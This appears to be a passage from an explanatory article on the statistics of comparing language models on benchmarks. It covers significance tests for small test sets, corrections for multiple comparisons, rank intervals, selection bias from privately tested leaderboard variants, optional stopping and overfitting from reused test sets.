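Suppose A gets all 20 questions right and B gets 15 right, so A alone is right on five questions. The average difference is 25 points, with a standard error of √((0.25 − 0.25²) / 20), or 9.7 points. The z-score is 2.58, which is above 2.

The exact version of McNemar's test treats the five disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. All five tosses land the same way with probability 2/32, so the p-value is 0.0625 and A's lead is not significant. No result with only five disagreements can be significant on this test. A significant result requires at least six disagreements. Six that all favor the same model give a p-value of 0.031.

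Other reasonable tests give p-values between these two:

| Test of the 5–0 split | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired z-score, normal curve | 0.010 |
| Paired t-test, 19 degrees of freedom | 0.021 |
| McNemar's z-score of 2.24, normal curve | 0.025 |
| Exact McNemar test, mid-p version | 0.031 |
| Exact McNemar test | 0.0625 |

The mid-p version of the exact test counts only half the probability of the observed result, to offset the fact that exact tests on small counts produce far fewer false positives than their nominal 5 percent. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it for paired right-or-wrong answers. In Arawjo's simulations of equally good models with 20 questions, the exact test gave false positives 0.3 percent of the time and the mid-p version 0.9 percent. Across all the sample sizes tested, the mid-p version detected 33 percent of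 the real differences, compared with 28 percent for the exact test.

The Bayesian method gives stronger support for A. With separate flat priors for the two models and no use of the pairing, the probability that A's true accuracy is higher than B's is about 99 percent. So A is probably better, but when the models disagree on just five questions, whether the difference is significant depends on which test is used. An analyst should choose the test before seeing the scores, and a team with a lot at stake should write more questions.

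### Bowyer and colleagues' simulations

Small test sets are common partly because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. They also point out that researchers often divide large benchmarks into small subtasks and report a score for each.

To measure how often different intervals fail, they simulated models whose true accuracy was known. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100 percent. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then calculated intervals for each of the 80,000 sets by several methods and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy.

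With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval missed the true accuracy 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5. It missed more often with smaller test sets. The bootstrap failed in much the same way, because if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample is also all correct and the interval has zero width. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95 percent of the time at every test-set size.

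The Beta interval had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with accuracies concentrated around 17, 50 or 83 percent. The Beta intervals were then too wide for small test sets, but the problem quickly became smaller as questions were added. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good performance is better evidence that an interval can work well with small samples.

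The simulation of clustered questions gave each group its own difficulty. When data were scarce, neither the ordinary standard error nor the clustered one produced correct coverage, and the Wilson and exact intervals also failed because they ignore the grouping. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had correct coverage at all sizes. To fit it, the analyst draws 10,000 random combinations of overall accuracy and spread between groups, weights each by how well it predicts the observed scores, and takes the middle 95 percent of the weighted accuracies. However, this model matched the process that generated the data, and real passages of text may vary in difficulty in other ways.

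When two models were compared on small test sets, intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true difference far less than 95 percent of the time, for both paired and unpaired answers. The t distribution improved coverage for unpaired comparisons, but its intervals could be more than 100 points wide. When Bowyer and colleagues held the two true accuracies fixed, the paired normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one for equally good models, but worse as the gap between the models grew. The two-standard-error rule is therefore more reliable for testing whether a lead is zero than for estimating its size.

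Arawjo's simulations support this distinction. Between equally good models, a paired t-test gave false positives an average of 1.9 percent of the time with 20 questions and 4.2 percent with 100, below the intended 5 percent, but the worst case was 8.3 percent. When two equally good models disagree on exactly four of 20 questions, one model wins all four one time in eight, which gives a z-score of 2.24. With three or fewer disagreements, the z-score can't reach 2. The averages are probably low because many of the simulated pairs rarely disagreed.

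### Is "a few hundred" the right boundary?

In the title of their paper, Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". They left the boundary vague to avoid implying that a fixed number separates safe sample sizes from unsafe ones. They accept that the approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but reply that an analyst cannot easily know in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. They also respond to criticisms that Bayesian methods are subjective and slow, noting that flat priors keep the analyst's expectations out of the result and that their slowest calculation took only a fifth of a second.

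Miller uses the normal approximation throughout, provided a benchmark has "a large number of questions". Miller also suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, but this figure comes from a power calculation and is unrelated to the shape of the distribution. One of Miller's hypothetical comparisons uses HumanEval, which has 164 questions, fewer than most people would call a few hundred.

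The normal approximation works well for Miller's comparison of two models on 164 questions. For a model that scores 86.7 percent, the usual interval is 81.5 to 91.9 percent and the Wilson interval is 80.7 to 91.1 percent. Miller's paired standard error of 2.1 points implies that the two models disagreed on only about a dozen questions. One model being right on 8 of them and the other on 3 would fit. That split has a mid-p value of 0.15, against 0.14 from Miller's z-score and 0.23 from the exact test, and none of the three is significant. If the models had scored 99 percent on the same questions, the usual interval would have been unreliable.

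Arawjo's results also show that the boundary depends on the scores. The work accompanies a software package, *evalstats*, that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. One set of simulations used twelve true accuracies, seven of which were at most 10 percent or at least 90. Another drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the truth. The coverage of 95 percent intervals for a single model was:

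| Questions | Usual interval, simulated | Usual interval, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 90.7% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

For the usual interval, 100 questions were enough on the real benchmarks but too few on the simulated ones, which had many extreme accuracies. A minimum of "a few hundred" questions is therefore too cautious for a model that scores 60 percent and not cautious enough for one that scores 99 percent. The Wilson interval was reliable in every column, so there is little reason to look for a minimum number of questions for a single score.

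The choice is harder for two models, because Arawjo disputes that the Bayesian methods are no worse on large samples. According to Arawjo, Bowyer and colleagues' paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because it relies on 10,000 random guesses, and fewer of them fit well enough to count as the data accumulate. Arawjo prefers an interval published by Bonett and Price in 2012. It adds two imaginary questions, one that only the first model gets right and one that only the second does, then applies the ordinary paired formula with a multiplier of 1.96. For the 5–0 split, the interval is 1 to 44 points, which only just excludes zero. Its coverage never fell below 90 percent in Arawjo's tests and averaged 98 percent on simulated data, so it is somewhat wider than it needs to be.

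No method of calculating intervals can make up for having too few test questions. Arawjo tested eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer-support tickets, using 120 tickets, and then repeatedly drew 20 of them at random. The prompt that scored highest on 20 tickets was an inferior one 43 percent of the time. With intervals widened to account for comparing all 28 pairs of prompts, *evalstats* ruled out the worst prompt in only 3 percent of the 20-ticket samples, compared with 97 percent of the samples with 80 tickets.

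## Many comparisons and winners chosen after the fact

Arawjo widened the intervals for the 28 pairs of prompts because the two-standard-error rule has a 5 percent error rate only for a single comparison that the analyst chose before seeing the scores.

### How false positives accumulate

When the null hypothesis is true, a test at the 5 percent level gives a non-significant result 95 percent of the time. If twenty independent tests are run on true null hypotheses, the probability that none is significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is.

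The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

| Tests of true null hypotheses | Chance of at least one significant result, if independent | Multiplier after a Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
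| 5 | 23% | 2.58 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.81 |
| 20 | 64% | 3.02 |
| 36 | 84% | 3.20 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.48 |

A leaderboard with nine models has 36 pairs, which are not independent because a model with a lucky score will beat several others at once. If all nine models are equally good and their scores equally precise, at least one pair will differ significantly about 57 percent of the time, not the 84 percent expected from independent pairs. The exact multiplier that lowers this to 5 percent is 3.10, so Bonferroni's 3.20 is only slightly too strict. With the paired standard error of 1.78 points from the 500-question example, the Bonferroni multiplier raises the gap needed for significance from 3.5 points to 5.7.

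### Holm's procedure and the false discovery rate

Holm's procedure, from 1979, gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and finds more real differences. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose that 10 of 36 null hypotheses are true. The analyst can reject at most 26 others before reaching the first true one, so the cut-off at that point is no higher than 0.05/10. This is the Bonferroni cut-off for ten tests, and it keeps the chance of rejecting any of the ten true null hypotheses at or below 5%.

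In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a method that instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of significant results that are false. For K comparisons, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 2 × 0.05/K, and so on. The last p-value below its cut-off and all smaller ones count as significant.

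Six invented p-values show how the methods differ:

| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni leaves one, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

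Holm's procedure suits a published ranking or a claim that one model is the best, because a single false result could become the main finding. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, such as when a developer tests 200 prompts to find a few worth studying further. The developer can tolerate some false leads because the next round of testing will expose them. Someone who decided in advance to compare two particular models needs no correction, however many others are on the leaderboard.

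### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to nine models in a table from Meta's report on Llama 3, with MMLU scores from 69.4 to 89.9 percent. Because the table gives only overall scores, Chandrahas rebuilt each model's 14,042 marks as a list of ones and zeros matching its score. Chandrahas then compared each model with every other using an unpaired permutation test, which shuffles two models' marks together many times and counts how often the shuffling alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

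Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs, even though the question was only about the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant:

| Higher model | Lower model | Gap in points | Unpaired z-score | Paired z-score by Wang's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
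| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

All three gaps pass the two-standard-error rule when tested alone. The other 33 gaps were clearly significant, so when Holm's procedure reached these three, the cut-off was a p-value of 0.05/3, or a z-score of 2.39. By the usual formula, GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead has a z-score of 2.38, which narrowly misses the cut-off. Holm's procedure stops at the first failure, so the other two gaps were not significant either.

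The result depends on the choice of correction. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all three gaps would have been significant, because the 33 easy results raise the cut-off for the last three almost to 0.05. Adding weak models to a leaderboard therefore makes it easier for a small gap at the top to count as significant, which is a good reason not to use this method to name a winner.

The three non-significant gaps are also weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because the test was unpaired. If Wang's approximation holds for these models, all three gaps would have been significant in a paired test, even after Holm's correction.

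### How uncertain is a rank?

Readers of a leaderboard often care more about a model's rank than its score. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) turn corrected pairwise tests into an interval for each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse. In the MMLU example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would each have a rank interval of 1 to 2, and Llama 3 405B would be third.

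Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method on simulated leaderboards with 10 or 30 models. When some models were exactly tied, each tied model's true rank was the whole range of places it shared. Bootstrap intervals then contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time, while the intervals based on Holm's procedure did so 98 percent of the time. Without ties, both methods had at least 98 percent coverage. The bootstrap probably fails with ties because it treats small observed gaps as real.

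The intervals also depend on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, used results for 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single, certain rank. When they averaged within subjects, leaving only 57 observations, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. When they averaged within prompt wordings, the ranks were nearly certain again, even with only 57 wordings, so the overlap came from differences between subjects and not just from having fewer observations.

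Subjects are the better unit for a claim about knowledge in general, for the same reason that related questions need a clustered standard error. The certain ranks apply only to these questions and prompts. Many of them also reflected differences too small to matter in practice. When Neuhof and Benjamini tested whether models differed by more than 2 points, the intervals overlapped whichever unit they used.

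These intervals are valid for a model chosen in advance. A reader who looks up the interval for the top-ranked model has chosen that model by its score, and so needs wider intervals that hold for all the models at once. The analyst calculates these by applying Holm's procedure to all the pairwise tests together instead of to each model's tests separately.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. If the variants are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the published score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the variants' common true score.

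| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

On 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent has a standard error of 1.79 points. If ten such models had independent scores, the best would score about 82.8 percent, which is 2.8 points too high. Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same questions, which reduces this inflation. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the inflation would be 1.9 points.

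This selection also makes comparisons with other developers unfair. If a rival has an equally good model and tests it once, the best of ten will appear significantly better about 14 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent if each developer ran only one test. As with unequal tuning, the published standard error does not account for this bias.

Real variants usually differ in quality, so the highest scorer tends to be a better model, but luck also tends to raise its score. Testing it again on new questions separates quality from that luck, because the new score doesn't include the luck that helped the model get selected.

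### Private variants on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model, Bradley–Terry, converts the votes into scores, usually between about 1,000 and 1,500 for the models discussed here. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies were testing many variants privately and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, the model then made public took second place.

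Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by simulating variants with an average score of 1,200 and recording the highest score. The paper reports inconsistent gains from this simulation, about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from only 10 in another.

They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

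The leaderboard's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that any company could test multiple variants, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. Overlap alone is weak evidence that a gap is due to chance, but the operators are right about this pair. If the study's error bars are 95 percent intervals, the 17-point gap between the copies is only about 1.1 standard errors. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it may reflect a real difference in quality.

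The operators also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck in their scores. It argues that finding the best variant is "part of a benchmark's job". LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this effect disappears as new votes come in.

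An inflation of 11 points is plausible. The best of 50 scores is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, so an 11-point inflation implies a standard error of about 5 points. But the Aya-Vision-8B scores had standard errors of about 11 points, and choosing the best of 50 such scores would add about 24 points. The inflation therefore depends heavily on how many votes each variant has received when the company chooses.

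If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. This would not remove all the bias from selection if the old votes still count towards the score. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, about 60 percent of the bias would remain, or 6.6 of the 11 points. Discarding the votes used for selection would remove the bias immediately.

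Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the operators' first reply avoided the main issue, which was that companies could still submit dozens of models, publish the best score and keep the rest private. Publishing all the scores would help readers judge how good a company's models usually are and estimate the selection bias.

### Stopping when the result is significant

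A developer can also stop testing at a favourable moment, which statisticians call optional stopping. Suppose that methods A and B are equally good, and their developer trains each ten times and finds no significant difference. The developer adds ten more runs and tests again, then ten more, and stops as soon as the gap exceeds two standard errors.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, discusses a table of how the chance of a false positive grows under this procedure. The test is of whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero, when it really is. The standard calculation, for tests at equal intervals with a known standard deviation, gives:

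| Number of times the analyst tests | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

These chances grow more slowly than they would with independent tests, because each new test reuses all the earlier data. But they still approach 100 percent, so an analyst who never stops testing will eventually get a significant result.

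When Mayo presented the table at a conference, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht asked what its figures were probabilities of. Mayo answered that they describe the whole procedure. Each figure is the chance that someone following this stopping rule rejects a true null hypothesis at or before a given number of trials. The final z-score is calculated correctly, but values above 2 are no longer rare under this stopping rule.

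One solution is to fix the number of runs in advance. Another is to plan the interim tests and require a gap of more than two standard errors at each. For five equally spaced tests, requiring about 2.41 standard errors keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. A live leaderboard has the same problem if its readers check it every day and announce a new leader whenever the gap passes two standard errors.

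### One test set, used for years

Thousands of developers may use the same benchmark for years, keeping the changes that raised their scores and dropping the rest. Later models then depend on the test questions, even if nobody trains on them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a test set no longer gives a valid estimate once a team has changed its model in response to an earlier score.

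In theory, this feedback is much worse than testing many models without it. If developers fix k models in advance, keeping all their scores accurate requires a test set whose size grows with the logarithm of k. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that if each model can depend on earlier scores, the size must grow with √k, even if the organisers release the scores in a way designed to limit overfitting. Going from a thousand models to a million would double the required size in the first case and multiply it by about 32 in the second.

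Mayo mentions an attack called "wacky boosting", devised by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, that exploits this feedback. Suppose that a contestant has to predict 4,000 yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them:

1. The contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Their scores average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.
2. The contestant keeps the lists that scored above 50 percent, which is about half of them. These average 50.6 percent.
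3. For each label, the contestant submits the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

The final list scores about 61 percent, which is 14 standard errors above chance, but it would score 50 percent on new labels. The best of the 1,000 random lists would have scored only about 52.6 percent. An ordinary correction for 1,001 submissions would still count a z-score of 14 as significant, because such corrections assume that the contestant wrote the last list without using the scores of the others.

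### What happened on new test sets

Recht and colleagues checked for this kind of overfitting by building new test sets for two popular image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they followed the original process as closely as they could, then tested years of published models on the new images (*train test split*, 2025). *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers attributed most of the fall to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting.

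The old ImageNet scores therefore predicted accuracy on the new images poorly. With 50,000 test images, their standard errors were only about 0.2 points, far too small to explain an 11-point drop. But the two-standard-error rule is for comparing models, and the comparisons between models held up well on the new images.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), examined more than 100 contests on the Kaggle platform. Contestants could check their progress repeatedly on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

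Recht, who worked on both studies, concluded that reusing a test set is much less dangerous in practice than the theory implies. This conclusion is part of Recht's wider case against significance testing in machine learning. By Mayo's account, Recht also seemed to doubt that competitions need hidden test data or limits on submissions, and admitted having "no idea" why the predicted overfitting does not appear.

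Mayo was not persuaded, because the evidence might show only that the formal analysis does not describe real competitions, or that contestants rarely try to game them. Competitions also have safeguards, including hidden test data, so their good record is not evidence that the safeguards are unnecessary. Mayo also noticed that tests of whether public and final accuracies were identical often gave low p-values, but allowed that the differences might be small. With large test sets, even tiny differences would produce low p-values, so this objection is weaker than the one about safeguards.

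In a comment on Mayo's post, the statistician Christian Hennig argued that unequal tuning is a bigger problem than competitions. A correction for multiple comparisons cannot fix unequal tuning, because nobody has counted all the data sets, measures and settings that researchers tried for their own method.

### Why there was less overfitting than expected

One explanation is that developers use the feedback less aggressively than an attacker would. Avrim Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the test set, so the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of k. According to Allouah and Duchi, Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

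*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* reports that ImageNet models agree in their predictions much more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proves that such similarity limits overfitting. When models' scores are correlated, the best score is less inflated. Among 1,000 equally good models, the best score will be on average 3.24 standard errors too high if the scores are independent, but only about 1 standard error too high if they have a correlation of 0.9.

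Fregonara and colleagues tested a mild form of test-set reuse. They trained 36,000 models on two image-classification benchmarks and three language tasks, using eight network designs for each. For every design, they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and selected the best using either separate validation data or the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits.

Selecting on the test set raised average scores by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. When every design had this advantage, the rankings stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, only one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. When only one design had the advantage, that design overtook at least one other in 18 of 40 cases. The bias therefore mostly cancels when both sides of a comparison have it, but can easily reverse the result when only one does.

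Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small relative to other noise because in 35 of the 40 cases it was less than the standard deviation between runs. That comparison understates the problem, because averaging 30 runs would divide the noise by about 5.5 but leave the bias unchanged. A bias of half a standard deviation would then be 2.7 standard errors. Random search is also a weak way to exploit a test set, as they acknowledge, because it chooses each combination of settings without using earlier scores.

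The reassuring evidence may not apply to newer language-model benchmarks that report scores for many tasks. A model can lead on one task, or under one weighting of the tasks, without leading overall, so many more submissions can set some kind of record. Allouah and Duchi prove that if users can weight the tasks as they like, the Ladder's advantage disappears once the number of tasks reaches a multiple of log k. In the worst case, the required test set size then grows with √k again.

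Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the danger with an attack similar to wacky boosting on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two existing models should answer each question. The attacker combined the successful rules by majority vote, and Allouah and Duchi tested the combined system on questions they had held back. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the combined system falsely appeared to be the best model in 48.5 percent of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the leaderboard showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks, the figure was 95.2 percent. The combined system never ranked first on the held-back questions.

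The attack used 2,048 random submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, which no ordinary developer would make. Allouah and Duchi do not determine how often normal development causes the same problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which scores influenced later models and test those models on new questions, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

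## What a significant difference does not tell you

Suppose Model A leads by 4 points on the 500-question benchmark, with a standard error of 1.78. The questions are independent, the analyst paired the answers, and nobody picked this comparison after seeing the scores. The z-score is 2.25 and the p-value is 2.5 percent, which means that if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in 1 experiment in 40. The p-value is not the chance that the models are equally good, and it is a poor guide to the size of A's true lead.

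### The chance that the null hypothesis is true

According to Goodman (1993), medical researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below the threshold, and regard the null hypothesis as unlikely to be true. The probability that it is true depends partly on how often such null hypotheses are true, which the test does not measure.

Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 changes to its training method, of which 100 really improve the model and 900 do nothing. Its tests have 50 percent power, so 50 of the 100 real improvements are significant. So are 5 percent of the 900 useless changes, or 45. The null hypothesis is therefore true for 45 of the 95 significant results, or 47 percent. Other starting assumptions give very different answers:

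| Share of changes that really help | Power | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 36% |
| 10% | 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 17% | 73% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |

About half of the false results will look like harm. If the laboratory ignores those, the 47 percent falls to 31.

Results that only just reach significance are less reliable than these averages. A change with a true benefit of 2.8 standard errors, which gives 80 percent power, is about 4.8 times as likely as a useless change to produce a z-score close to 1.96. If one change in ten has this benefit and the rest are useless, the odds that a change with such a z-score helps are 4.8 to 9, so it has a 65 percent chance of being useless.

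All this assumes that many changes have exactly no effect. That may be roughly true of small adjustments to a training method, but two models from different developers almost never have exactly the same accuracy, and the useful question is which one is better. Senn (2002) explains in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* that the meaning of a p-value depends heavily on whether a difference of exactly zero is plausible or only the direction of the difference is in doubt. If every true difference, in either direction, seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that B is really the better model would equal the one-tailed p-value, 1.2 percent here.

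Senn adds that such a flat prior is rarely appropriate. In model comparisons, leads of 1 point are much more common than leads of 20. If the true gaps between comparable models average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the probability that B is better rises to 2.7 percent, and the best estimate of A's lead falls from 4 points to 3.

Senn shows how much a prior can matter by imagining two analysts who both give a treatment a 50 percent chance of helping. One believes that if it doesn't help, it may do harm, and the other that it will do nothing. After the same marginally positive trial, the first is 95 percent sure that the treatment helps and the second is 95 percent sure that it does nothing. The example is extreme, because with a bell-shaped prior the second analyst would have to expect benefits of more than 100 standard errors, which would make a modest benefit look more like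 no effect.

### How many questions a comparison needs

In the laboratory example, more power meant a smaller share of false results. To calculate power, let s be the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences, so that the standard error (SE) with n questions is s/√n. The lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true lead is δ, the observed leads scatter around δ, and 80 percent of them are above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80 percent power, that point must coincide with the cut-off:

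δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE

Replacing SE with s/√n and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = 2.80² × s² / δ² = 7.85 × s² / δ²

Because δ is squared, detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many questions.

Miller uses the same formula but splits s² into data variance and prediction variance. In Miller's example, the data variance is 1/9 and the prediction variance is 0, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. (With the correct paired variance of 1/12, it would take 727.) Miller therefore advises that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

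A thousand questions is too few for many comparisons, because the example assumes that the evaluator scores each model by the probability it assigns to the right answer. Marking a single answer right or wrong adds noise. By Wang's approximation, s² is about 0.16 for two models that score near 80 percent and 0.25 for two that score near 50 percent:

| True lead | Questions for 80% power, scores near 80% | Questions for 80% power, scores near 50% |
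|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12,600 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 3,140 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 1,400 | 2,180 |
| 5 points | 500 | 785 |
| 10 points | 126 | 196 |

With 1,000 questions and scores near 80 percent, a test would detect a true 3-point lead only 66 percent of the time.

If the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test will detect 80 percent of the time. Averaging repeated answers to each question lowers this minimum, as in Miller's 198-question example. On the 500-question benchmark, the minimum is 5 points. A's observed lead of 4 points is smaller yet still significant, because the threshold for significance is 3.5 points. But if A's true lead is 4 points, the test had only a 61 percent chance of detecting it.

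That last calculation is useful only if the assumed true lead is based on something other than the experiment's own result. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against calculating power from an experiment's own outcome. This method always gives a power of about 50 percent for a z-score of 1.96, so the result only restates the p-value.

### Power in language-processing research before 2020

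Card and colleagues asked whether typical experiments in language processing could detect the improvements they reported. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons, including 57 claims of improvement, from 14 papers that used GLUE, a then-popular set of language-understanding tests. They used past results to predict how often a new model would agree with the best existing one, and from that estimated how large an improvement had to be for each test to detect it reliably.

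| Test | Questions | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the smallest detectable one. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that, with such tests, about 46 percent of the comparisons would have had adequate power and about 51 percent would have been significant. These estimates depend on regressions fitted to a small number of papers, but the shortage of questions on the smallest tests is too large for that to explain it. Card and colleagues suggested that researchers consider retiring MRPC and SST-2.

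Studies that asked people to rate a model's writing had even less power. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference, and 69 percent used 100 or fewer items. With the variation typical of their data, the most common design, which used three raters and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. Machine translation tests had more power. A standard test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75 percent chance of detecting a one-point gain in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

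The models in this survey are long out of date, but the calculation still applies to any benchmark where leading models differ by a point or less.

### Why significant leads tend to be exaggerated

Low power also makes significant results overstate the true lead. Suppose A's true lead is one standard error, or 1.78 points. Only 17 percent of experiments would find a significant difference. An observed lead must be at least 3.5 points to be significant, about twice the true lead, and the significant results average 4.4 points, or 2.5 times the true lead.

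| True lead, in standard errors | Power | Average significant result, as a multiple of the true lead | Significant results that favour the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | under 0.01% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.13 | almost none |
| 3.6 | 95% | 1.03 | almost none |

Card and colleagues illustrate the effect with two dialogue systems, where 65 percent of people prefer one to the other. If researchers ask only 25 people, the test has about 30 percent power. A result in favour of the better system is significant only if at least 18 of the 25, or 72 percent, choose it. Every such result therefore overstates the system's popularity by at least 7 percentage points, however carefully the researchers ran the survey.

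The average over all experiments is still correct, so a reader who sees every result will not be misled. Looking only at the significant results exaggerates the improvement, much as publishing the best of many variants inflates a score. A journal that accepts only significant improvements will therefore overstate them, most of all when test sets are small.

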